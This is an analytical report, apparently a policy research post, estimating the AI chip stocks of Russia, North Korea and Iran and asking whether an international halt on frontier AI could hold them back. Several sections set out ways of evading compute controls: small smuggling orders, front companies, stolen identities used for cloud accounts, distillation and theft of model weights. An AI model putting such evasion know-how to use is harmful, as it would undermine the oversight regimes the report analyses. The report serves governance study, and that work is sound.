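RFE/RL (2025) reported an unconfirmed claim that Sberbank had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. These would equal about 2,900 H100s if they were all A100s, or 9,000 if they were all H100s. Together with the six machines, they would give Russia between 4,500 and 10,600 H100-equivalents, or about 0.02 to 0.05 percent of the April 2026 world total.

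The real number could fall outside that range. If the claim about Sberbank is false, Russia may have little more than 2,000. Military machines and unreported purchases by other companies could push the total to 20,000 or more. A secret cluster of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is much less plausible, because it would need hundreds of megawatts of electricity and more chips than anyone has reported entering Russia.

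Trade data also suggest that Russia has few AI chips. The Wall Street Journal found that by 2024 Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips important for AI were 84 percent below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of the remaining imports, up from about 22 percent in 2021. But customs records miss smuggled goods. KSE Institute's *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026), a Ukrainian study of sanctioned trade, also has no data from the United Arab Emirates and only partial data from Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, all places that smugglers would be likely to use.

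### The October drone strikes

On the night of 7 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, which housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The next night they hit the company's largest data centre, at Kaluga, and two nights later the one at Vladimir, which housed a third supercomputer, Galushkin. Yandex said that several modules at Kaluga were completely disabled, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026).

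Accounts of the damage to the supercomputers conflict. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), republished from T-invariant, draws on T-invariant's interviews with four computing specialists, who all believed that Yandex had lost a serious amount of computing capacity. Yandex cools its machines with filtered outside air, so smoke could have carried soot onto circuit boards that the fire didn't reach. Soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits, and other products of a fire corrode metal. Cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

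Yandex denied this on 26 October. It said that all three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer sites, and that they would train foundation models again once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company was still setting them up, according to a statement in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

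Yandex, unlike the specialists, could examine the machines. But its shares had fallen after the second strike, which gave it a reason to reassure investors, and a chip that still works when it is moved can have soot damage. Both accounts imply that about 1,200 H100-equivalents, most of the computing power Russia has publicly disclosed, were out of use in late October. If Yandex is right, the chips are only temporarily out of use, but if the specialists are right, Russia has lost chips that it cannot legally replace.

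The strikes also led Putin to sign a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. This is a considerable concession for a government that wants independence in AI.

### How good are Russian models?

Russia's main families of AI models are Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, and that China was about as far behind the United States. Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) quotes him as blaming a shortage of compute. Chinese developers can run many experiments in parallel, so they find out sooner which designs and training methods work.

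Gref's estimate of half a year is probably optimistic, since his own bank makes GigaChat. About a year earlier, according to To Vima, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, below some old versions of ChatGPT. LM Arena's rankings come from users who compare answers from different models.

To Vima reports that some leading Russian models are based on Chinese open-source ones, which makes the two assessments easier to reconcile. A company that adapts a recent Chinese model can stay fairly close to Chinese developers even if it couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. If a halt stopped Chinese companies from releasing better models, Russian developers would lose their main shortcut.

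Both companies have a large market at home. Huxiu reports that 71 million people a month use Yandex's browser, which includes an AI assistant. But Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state. He blames weak property rights and concentrated political power, and notes that some of the most successful technology companies with Russian founders now operate abroad. One of them, Nebius, is based in the Netherlands and sells AI computing power to Microsoft.

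Russia has also lost many of the people who could build better models, and more chips would not solve that problem. Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists went abroad in 2022 and have not returned. A former Russian technology worker who emigrated herself told the Wall Street Journal that, by her own estimate, 70 to 80 percent of the country's most talented AI workers had left.

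Most Russian companies that buy AI hardware want to run models, not train large ones. CNews Analytics' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) interviewed large customers and manufacturers between July and September and found that most customers wanted moderate systems for this purpose rather than the largest clusters. Chips spread among banks and factories are harder to combine for one large training run, though a government could requisition them.

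Running models is also the easiest job for non-Nvidia chips. The Russian IT group T1 tested more than 20 models on various chips, and some alternatives answered questions about documents as well as Nvidia's did at 40 to 50 percent of the cost, though T1 found no complete replacement for Nvidia (Компьютерра, *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена*, 2026). Russia could therefore run AI services on Chinese chips and save its scarce Nvidia ones for training.

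### North Korea

North Korea has worked on AI since at least 2013, when it set up an AI research institute. Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reviewed the country's published AI research for the website 38 North in 2024. He found civilian projects, a project that used machine learning in a war game, and some joint work with scholars in China. He thought sanctions had probably made it harder for North Korea to get AI hardware.

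Most of the AI work in North Korea's papers and drones needs little compute. A laboratory can train a program that recognises faces, or steers a drone towards a target, on a few gaming graphics cards. The papers and drones are therefore consistent with a national stock of a few dozen H100-equivalents. The stock could also be several hundred, since a few suitcases could hold enough chips. Anything above 1,000 would be surprising, but there is no firm evidence for a lower or upper limit.

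Outsiders also have fewer ways to check than they used to. A UN panel of experts tracked North Korea's sanctions breaches until 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority.

North Korea could afford many more chips. According to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. H100s cost about $31,000 each that year. Even at twice that price, the stolen money would in theory have bought about 24,000 of them, probably more than Russia has. Those chips would need about 34 megawatts of electricity, based on Epoch AI's figures for similar clusters, and North Korea could supply that to one favoured site despite its blackouts.

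The thieves lose part of the money in laundering it, and the rest also has to pay for missiles and imported fuel. Finding a seller would be even harder. An order for 24,000 chips is large enough to attract investigators, who might miss an order for 200.

Despite its alliance with North Korea, Russia has hardly any advanced chips to spare for it. Russia can still train North Korean engineers and share methods, as their 2024 treaty allows. China has far more chips and a busy black market in them.

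### Iran

Iran has a real technology industry and higher ambitions than North Korea. Khamenei said in 2021 that Iran should become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. Its government set up a national AI organisation in 2024, and in March 2025 it presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University in Tehran. The platform used open-source models, so it provides little evidence of whether Iran can train its own.

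Iran's best-known supercomputer is Simorgh, which Amirkabir University opened in 2021 with an announced capacity of 0.56 petaflops. Russia's Chervonenkis is rated at 21.5 petaflops in the Top500 ranking. If the two figures are comparable, Simorgh has the computing power of about 13 H100s, and its owner would not have to declare it under MIRI's draft. Its capacity for AI may be even lower, because supercomputer ratings measure more precise arithmetic than AI needs.

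Iran's universities, companies and armed forces must have other chips. Iran probably has fewer in total than Russia, because its economy is much smaller and it was already under an American embargo when Russian companies could still buy chips freely. It plausibly has between a few hundred and about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Any figure from before the 2026 war is doubtful, because air strikes or power cuts can disable data centres, and Iran was already short of electricity.

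According to Kiselev, sanctions helped Iranian technology companies in the 2010s by keeping foreign competitors out, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly. Members of the elite then seized the successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. A state programme can buy chips without entrepreneurs, but building an industry that uses the chips well would be harder without them.

The next table compares the estimates, which leave out most gaming cards. People buy these cards in large numbers everywhere. Some can do a third as much AI arithmetic as an H100, but they are much harder to combine into a large cluster.

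| State | H100-equivalents | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 14 million | Epoch AI's total and share, 2026 | Fairly high, already too low |
| China | About 2 million | Epoch AI's total and share, 2026 | Medium, because of smuggling |
| Russia | 4,500 to 10,600 | Known machines plus Sberbank's reported purchases, 2021 to 2025 | Low; 2,000 to 20,000 is possible |
| Iran | A few hundred to 2,000 | Inference from one machine and from Russia's total | Very low |
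| North Korea | A few dozen to several hundred | Inference from the kind of research it publishes | Very low |

### What the export controls forbid

The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022. The ban also covers some foreign products made with American equipment, software or designs. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union are among the other governments that KSE Institute lists as having export controls on Russia. TSMC, ASML and the main makers of AI memory outside China are all based in places on the list. China, India, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are not on it.

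Restrictions on North Korea and Iran are older. A 2017 Security Council resolution bars every country, including China and Russia, from selling computers or other electronics to North Korea. The United States has kept a broad embargo on Iran for decades, and the UN sanctions that returned in 2025 cover goods for nuclear and missile work. No UN rule prevents a Chinese company from selling ordinary servers to an Iranian bank, although the United States might punish the company.

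China's access to American chips has changed several times. The US restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025, then prepared to allow sales of the stronger H200, then tightened the limits again in November 2026. As long as China cannot rely on American supplies, it has a reason to keep its own chips at home.

### Smuggling

China's experience shows that smugglers can evade export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

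Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first counted chips that court cases and press investigations had found missing from legal supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which may be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80 percent.

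The methods were often simple. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

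If smugglers brought Russia 1 percent of the computing power they brought China, Russia would gain 6,600 H100-equivalents and perhaps double its stock. It does not seem to have smuggled in that many. RFE/RL describes Russia's unofficial imports through Kazakhstan as slow and small, with Chinese and Indian sellers wary of Russian customers. A former Russian technology executive told the Wall Street Journal that the crucial problem was buying chips "at scale". Smugglers had several advantages in China, including rich buyers and dozens of competing dealers, who break no Chinese law by selling restricted American chips.

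Those dealers are a bigger opportunity for North Korea. Epoch AI cites one who said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of that size might equal North Korea's entire stock, and the chips would enter the country across a border that North Korean traders know well. Small orders are also safer. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent inspectors to see the equipment installed.

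Iran has long imported embargoed goods through traders in Dubai and could probably get chips the same way. As with Russia, getting a few hundred would be much easier than getting tens of thousands.

### Buying from China

Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying its most advanced AI chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive.

China may have too few chips to spare. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* says Sberbank would most likely buy Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, but Chinese technology companies have already placed large orders, including a $5.6 billion order from ByteDance. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute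 as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

Chinese companies' fear of American restrictions is another obstacle. An older Carnegie Endowment analysis predicted that most of them would respect the sanctions on Russia, because they had seen what such restrictions did to Huawei. Huawei has less to fear, since it is already under them.

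Neither obstacle would matter much if Xi decided to supply Russia with the chips. Huawei aims to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. By its published specifications, each is about half as powerful as an H100, so 1 percent of the year's output would give Russia nearly 4,000 H100-equivalents. Losing that many chips would barely affect a large buyer like ByteDance. China could even more easily give a few hundred chips to Iran or North Korea, although giving them to North Korea would break a UN resolution that China voted for.

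### Renting compute abroad

A company can train a model on rented chips. Chinese companies can generally rent American chips in foreign data centres without breaking US law, if neither the customer nor the purpose is on a forbidden list. *Diversion and resale* leaves this rented compute out of its total.

Nobody knows how much computing power Russia, North Korea and Iran rent from cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is so wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the US government either. If the government cannot measure China's use on that scale, it might easily miss a Russian or Iranian customer renting through a front company.

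American cloud providers cannot legally serve US-sanctioned Sberbank or customers in Iran and North Korea. Putin's decree on foreign data centres will therefore be most useful with providers in countries that ignore those sanctions, or for Russian companies not under sanctions. North Korean IT workers already use stolen identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, and they could use the same identities to open cloud accounts.

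Rented compute is less secure than owned compute because the provider can watch how much a customer uses and cut off access during a training run. Renting suits a government that wants occasional experiments better than one planning a project that other states would try to stop.

### Data centres in friendly neighbours

The balance of computing power near Russia could change quickly. In October 2026 the Kazakh financial company Freedom Holding announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Nvidia's standard server holds eight chips, and each B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the full order would come to about 6,000 H100-equivalents. That is five times the combined capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers, and could match Russia's total computing power.

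No source reports that any of these chips have gone to Russia or that anyone plans to send them there. Timur Turlov, the Russian-born businessman who leads Freedom Holding, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with the country. The US government has required licences for exports of such chips to Kazakhstan since 2023, which lets it set conditions on their use.

Even so, the Kazakh government wants Russian companies to do more business there. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome, and said that Yandex was the biggest employer in Kazakhstan. Reuters reports that many Russian companies work in Central Asia without restrictions. If a Yandex subsidiary rented computing capacity in Astana, it would not have to move any hardware across a border, so customs checks would not detect the arrangement.

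Larger projects may follow. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* describes Firebird's plans for about 2 gigawatts of data centres in Armenia, Kazakhstan and other countries. With current chips, that much power could run over 2 million H100-equivalents, as many as all of China had in the April estimate. Most of this capacity is still only planned. Russia itself might struggle to power a comparable project. Putin told the AI Journey conference that shortages of electricity, power lines and components were becoming bottlenecks.

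Iran and North Korea have no equivalent. Most of Iran's richer neighbours host American forces, and some need American permission to get their own AI chips. North Korea borders only South Korea, China and Russia.

### Which routes would a halt close?

If the United States and China both joined, a halt like the one MIRI proposes would require them to track new chips and keep large clusters in monitored facilities. The table shows how this would affect each route to more computing power.

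| Route | Effect of a halt that includes China | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Few new chips could leave the supply chain unnoticed | Chips already on the black market |
| Buying from China | Closed | A secret Chinese sale |
| Renting in member states | Closed for large training runs | Running existing models, and small experiments |
| Data centres in neighbours | Closed if the host country joins | Existing clusters in countries that stay out |

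China's membership in the ban would affect purchases most. China is the only country outside the present controls that makes advanced AI chips in quantity, so if it stopped selling them, Russia, North Korea and Iran would have no legal source. Its membership would affect smuggling nearly as much, because dealers who now sell restricted chips openly in China would be breaking Chinese law. However, Beijing might not enforce that law against its own companies and friends.

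The black market might be most dangerous just before a halt took effect. Some Chinese companies own smuggled American chips, and under a halt they would be asked to declare their clusters to inspectors, including Americans. A company that feared punishment might secretly sell its chips instead, and North Korea would be an eager buyer. Washington and Beijing could reduce this risk by promising not to punish anyone who declared smuggled chips before a deadline.

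All three states would also have a reason to stockpile chips while the ban's founders were still negotiating. MIRI's plan would leave them less time to do so, because the United States and China would start tracking their own chips before agreeing on any limits.

Neighbouring countries would be harder to cover, since the founders cannot sign on Kazakhstan's behalf. The founders could refuse to supply it with new chips until it joined, and its government, which had just ordered 300 servers from Nvidia, would probably take that threat seriously. But if Kazakhstan stayed out, the founders would need its permission to inspect any B300s delivered to Astana before the halt.

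## Could a state with little computing power still build superintelligence?

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the best available comparison is with the strongest existing AI models. Russia might be able to train a model close to those in a year or two if it used nearly all its chips. Iran would need several years and North Korea decades. These times will shrink if training methods keep improving, and a state that starts from someone else's model can skip much of the work. A holdout's ability to learn from or copy others may therefore matter more than how many chips it has.

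### How long would one training run take?

Chips lose much of their peak speed while they wait for data, so a reasonable assumption is that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak. The time for a run is then:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

On this assumption, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, slightly longer than they would at half of peak speed.

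| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 300 | 3 months | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The last column matters because of a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes post-training, and many of the models took considerably less, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

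If Russia has between 4,500 and 10,600 H100-equivalents, it would need between nine months and just under two years to do 10^26 FLOP. Iran would need about four years with 2,000. North Korea would need 26 years with 300, and those chips would probably wear out first. The estimate for Russia is optimistic, because its chips belong to several owners in different cities and its best-known machines were out of service in late October.

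backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger model, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take 1.5 × 10^27. With 10,000 H100s, Russia would need over two years for a run the size of Fable's and twelve for the larger one.

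None of these models is a superintelligence, so a holdout would probably have to at least match them to build one, unless it found a method that needed much less computing power and that everyone else had missed.

### What else would a project need?

Developing a model takes more compute than the final training run. Developers first test many ideas at a smaller scale, and some of their large runs fail. If experiments and failures took three times as much compute as the final run, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to produce a 10^26 FLOP model, instead of the 290 days needed for the final run alone.

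A project also needs good training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. A holdout could copy a published dataset, but leading companies keep their best data private.

Skilled people may be even harder to get. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the research a halt would restrict. Russia has lost many of its AI specialists since 2022, and few foreign specialists would choose to move to North Korea.

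Finally, running the finished model takes a lot of memory. Nesov guesses that Claude's Opus 4 models have about 3.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill about 3,600 gigabytes. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could not load the model without heavy compression.

A state with 1,000 H100s would have much less trouble. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 9 × 10^11 FLOP in this case. If each chip ran at a tenth of its peak speed, the cluster could produce about 110,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. That would be a large research staff, but running it would occupy all the chips, leaving none to test its ideas.

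### How much would better algorithms help?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold saving takes ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years:

- At threefold a year, it takes 4.2 years.
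- At sixfold a year, it takes 2.6 years.

If training took a hundredth of the compute, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24. A state with 1,000 H100s could then train it in 29 days instead of eight years.

A state with few chips would therefore do better to wait for improvements before starting a long run. If a run would take T years with today's methods and the state first waits t years, the total time is t + T ÷ g^t. The next table gives the shortest total time for a run that would take 10^26 FLOP today.

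| H100-equivalents | No further progress | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500 years | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 300 | 26 years | 4.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 10,000 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |

Without better methods, 16 chips would need centuries to do the work of 10,000. If methods improve threefold a year, about six years of progress would close that gap. A ban that controlled chips perfectly but didn't restrict research would therefore delay superintelligence by only a few years.

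These growth rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten. Recent progress may also have been faster. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of how quickly OpenAI has reduced pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. METR estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, but measured progress in what the models can do has not sped up as much.

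A state with few chips may also gain less from better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If most recent progress was of this kind, North Korea could copy every published technique and still benefit much less than OpenAI does.

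A single discovery can sharply reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that a similar discovery during a halt would give the signatories little warning.

### Who would make the progress during a halt?

The threefold and sixfold estimates cover a period when many companies and universities were competing to improve AI and often published their methods. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would stop most of that work, including research on better training data.

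A holdout would have to make much of its own progress, and for that it would need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a state has a tenth of a leading developer's researchers and a thousandth of its research compute. The formula gives the state a pace of 0.1^0.55 × 0.001^0.45, or about 1.3 percent of the leader's. If the leader made its methods three times as efficient each year, the state would need over 300 years to cut the compute it needs a hundredfold.

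That number is too pessimistic to take literally. The formula is meant for companies with plenty of both inputs and may fail at such extremes. A state that is behind can also rediscover what others already know, which is much easier than finding something new because it knows a solution exists. But the formula would have to be very wrong for an isolated state with 1,000 chips to keep up the pace of recent years.

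The leading companies already hide some of their methods. In November 2026, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A holdout that relied on public papers would therefore start some way behind the frontier. It could catch up faster by hiring people who had worked at the leading companies, many of whom would lose their jobs in a halt.

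Countries with strong universities could also undermine the restriction on research if they stayed out of the ban and kept publishing, because their discoveries would help states the founders trust less, such as North Korea. The founders therefore need these countries to join even if they trust them not to build a superintelligence.

Some proposals would publish algorithmic progress instead of keeping it secret. One of them, which backslashN describes and calls Plan A, assumes that every cluster large enough to use that progress dangerously would be monitored. Kaplan's disclosure makes that assumption less safe, because it suggests that smaller clusters can already do more than outsiders thought. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

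### What could a holdout copy?

A holdout could start from existing open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. Any government can download them before a halt, and signatories could not get the copies back.

Post-training can greatly improve a downloaded model. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a better pretraining result.

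In ten days, 300 H100s could reach the post-training compute limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which wouldn't legally bind a state that hadn't joined. But the comparisons don't show how much compute the better post-training took, or whether a laboratory without Anthropic's and OpenAI's data and experience could repeat it.

A state could also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. It could keep doing this during a halt unless the companies offering the stronger models blocked suspicious customers. Distillation takes less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, but on its own it mostly brings the weaker model closer to the stronger one.

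A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, would have the trained model without having to train it. Unreleased models would be the most valuable to steal, because they could be well ahead of any model a state could download. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists protecting weights against theft among the measures governments must start work on early.

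A long halt would give thieves many years to try. If the chance of a successful theft were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about a third. The signatories could lower this risk by deleting their most dangerous models, but each would want proof that the others had done the same.

Copying would bring a holdout close to where the leaders stopped, so the danger depends on when they stopped. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could do much of AI research. If such a model already exists, the signatories would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. That is much harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

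### Could AI do the research?

AI agents could in principle replace the scientists that Russia, North Korea and Iran lack. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

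OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

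The agents' abilities are also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A holdout with few experienced engineers would have trouble making up for that weakness.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, and when the company asked them about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with those ideas. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, so people may not remain the main source of new ideas for long. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

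METR tried to measure how much AI assistance speeds up progress. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it did not run a controlled experiment. Tadepalli argues that AI assistance explains less than half of the increase once we account for the extra compute that Anthropic probably gave its researchers to test their additional ideas.

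If Tadepalli is right, a holdout with the same AI agents but few chips would get much less from them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred researchers would use about $88 million worth a year, which any of the three governments could afford for a priority project. But American companies could not legally sell to most of these customers, so the state would have to run the agents on its own chips, which it would also need for experiments.

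Economists disagree about how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which each input is of limited use without the other. With equal weights on labour (L) and compute (C), both measured relative to a leading developer's present level, one version of it is:

pace of progress = (½L^−0.2 + ½C^−0.2)^−5

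If L grows without limit, its term disappears and the pace approaches 32 × C, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up a leading developer only about 30-fold. A holdout with a thousandth of the leader's compute could reach only about 3 percent of the leader's present pace, however many AI agents it had. The leader's present pace is a threefold saving each year. At 3 percent of that pace, a hundredfold saving would take over a century.

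Greenblatt's formula has no such ceiling. It implies that a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute could match the leader's pace with about 285 times as much research labour. A state with 1,000 chips could hardly supply that much labour today, because AI agents need chips too and the leading developers use many agents themselves. Such a state might be able to supply it if future agents needed much less compute.

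The greatest danger is that AI could find better algorithms for building AI, which would make it better at finding the next ones, so progress would accelerate without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Davidson explains that many models of it depend on a number r, which people often estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research resources. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

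If efficiency tripled in a year while research resources doubled, r would be ln(3) ÷ ln(2), or about 1.6, and an explosion would follow once AI could do all the research. If resources grew fourfold instead, r would be about 0.8 and there would be no explosion. Nobody has measured either growth rate well enough to tell which case is closer to reality. Experts "disagree wildly" about whether an explosion would happen, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

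If r is high, a small stock of chips would delay a determined state but not stop it. The state would still need AI that can do all the research without people, and no published measure shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has this yet. Its r would also be lower if some improvements work only at large scale. Davidson thinks this effect is small for companies that regularly measure their progress, but unlike North Korea, those companies can test new algorithms in enormous training runs.

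### "A couple of years" or "many years"?

MIRI has published two estimates that seem to conflict. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stop, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says it would take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state" for better algorithms in non-member states to cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute.

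Both estimates could be right, because they are about different developers. For the estimate of a couple of years, Scher and colleagues cite a comparison of countries' AI by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The leading countries after the United States and China can buy advanced chips, and without enforcement they could keep doing so. The "many years" estimate is for a state that the coalition has cut off from chips and that must compensate with research. The estimates also have different endpoints, and catching up with today's best models could take much less time than overtaking them.

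The next developer after the United States and China would probably not be in Russia, North Korea or Iran. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have more money to spend on AI, easier access to chips, or both. The ban's founders would also have more influence over them. The MIRI team notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so a coalition could probably persuade them to join. If it did, Russia might become the most capable developer outside the coalition.

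Neither MIRI estimate describes Russia well. Russia has far more chips and engineers than MIRI's compute-poor state would need to be a nuisance, but unlike France, it cannot buy more chips. If Russia gathered its chips in one place and started from a Chinese open-weight model, it could perhaps match the frontier of late 2026 within two to five years. Going further could easily take more than a decade, because Russia would have few of its best researchers left and no new Chinese models to copy. However, nobody has good evidence about how fast an isolated country of Russia's size would advance.

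Iran could post-train a foreign model with the chips it probably has, but a large pretraining run would take years, and its data centres might not survive another war. North Korea could not realistically pretrain a frontier model. Its best chance would be to steal one, so its skilled hackers are more relevant to a ban than its AI institute.

The MIRI team gives no calculation for its "many years", and even many years might be too short, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If a holdout improved its methods at a tenth of the threefold yearly pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would gain about 12 percent a year and achieve a hundredfold saving in computing power in 42 years. At a fifth of the pace, it would take 21 years.

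Chip losses would offset gains from better methods. The MIRI team expects chips outside the coalition to break down and become obsolete. If a state lost a tenth of its chips each year without replacing them, the loss would cancel out nearly all of a 12 percent annual improvement in methods. A state cut off from new chips would therefore get no closer to a large training run unless its methods improved faster than its hardware decayed. Even a small supply of smuggled chips would change that, since it would only have to replace the losses.

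### When would a shortage of chips stop being a safeguard?

For now, too few chips would probably keep all three states from building superintelligence on their own for years. Four changes could end that protection:

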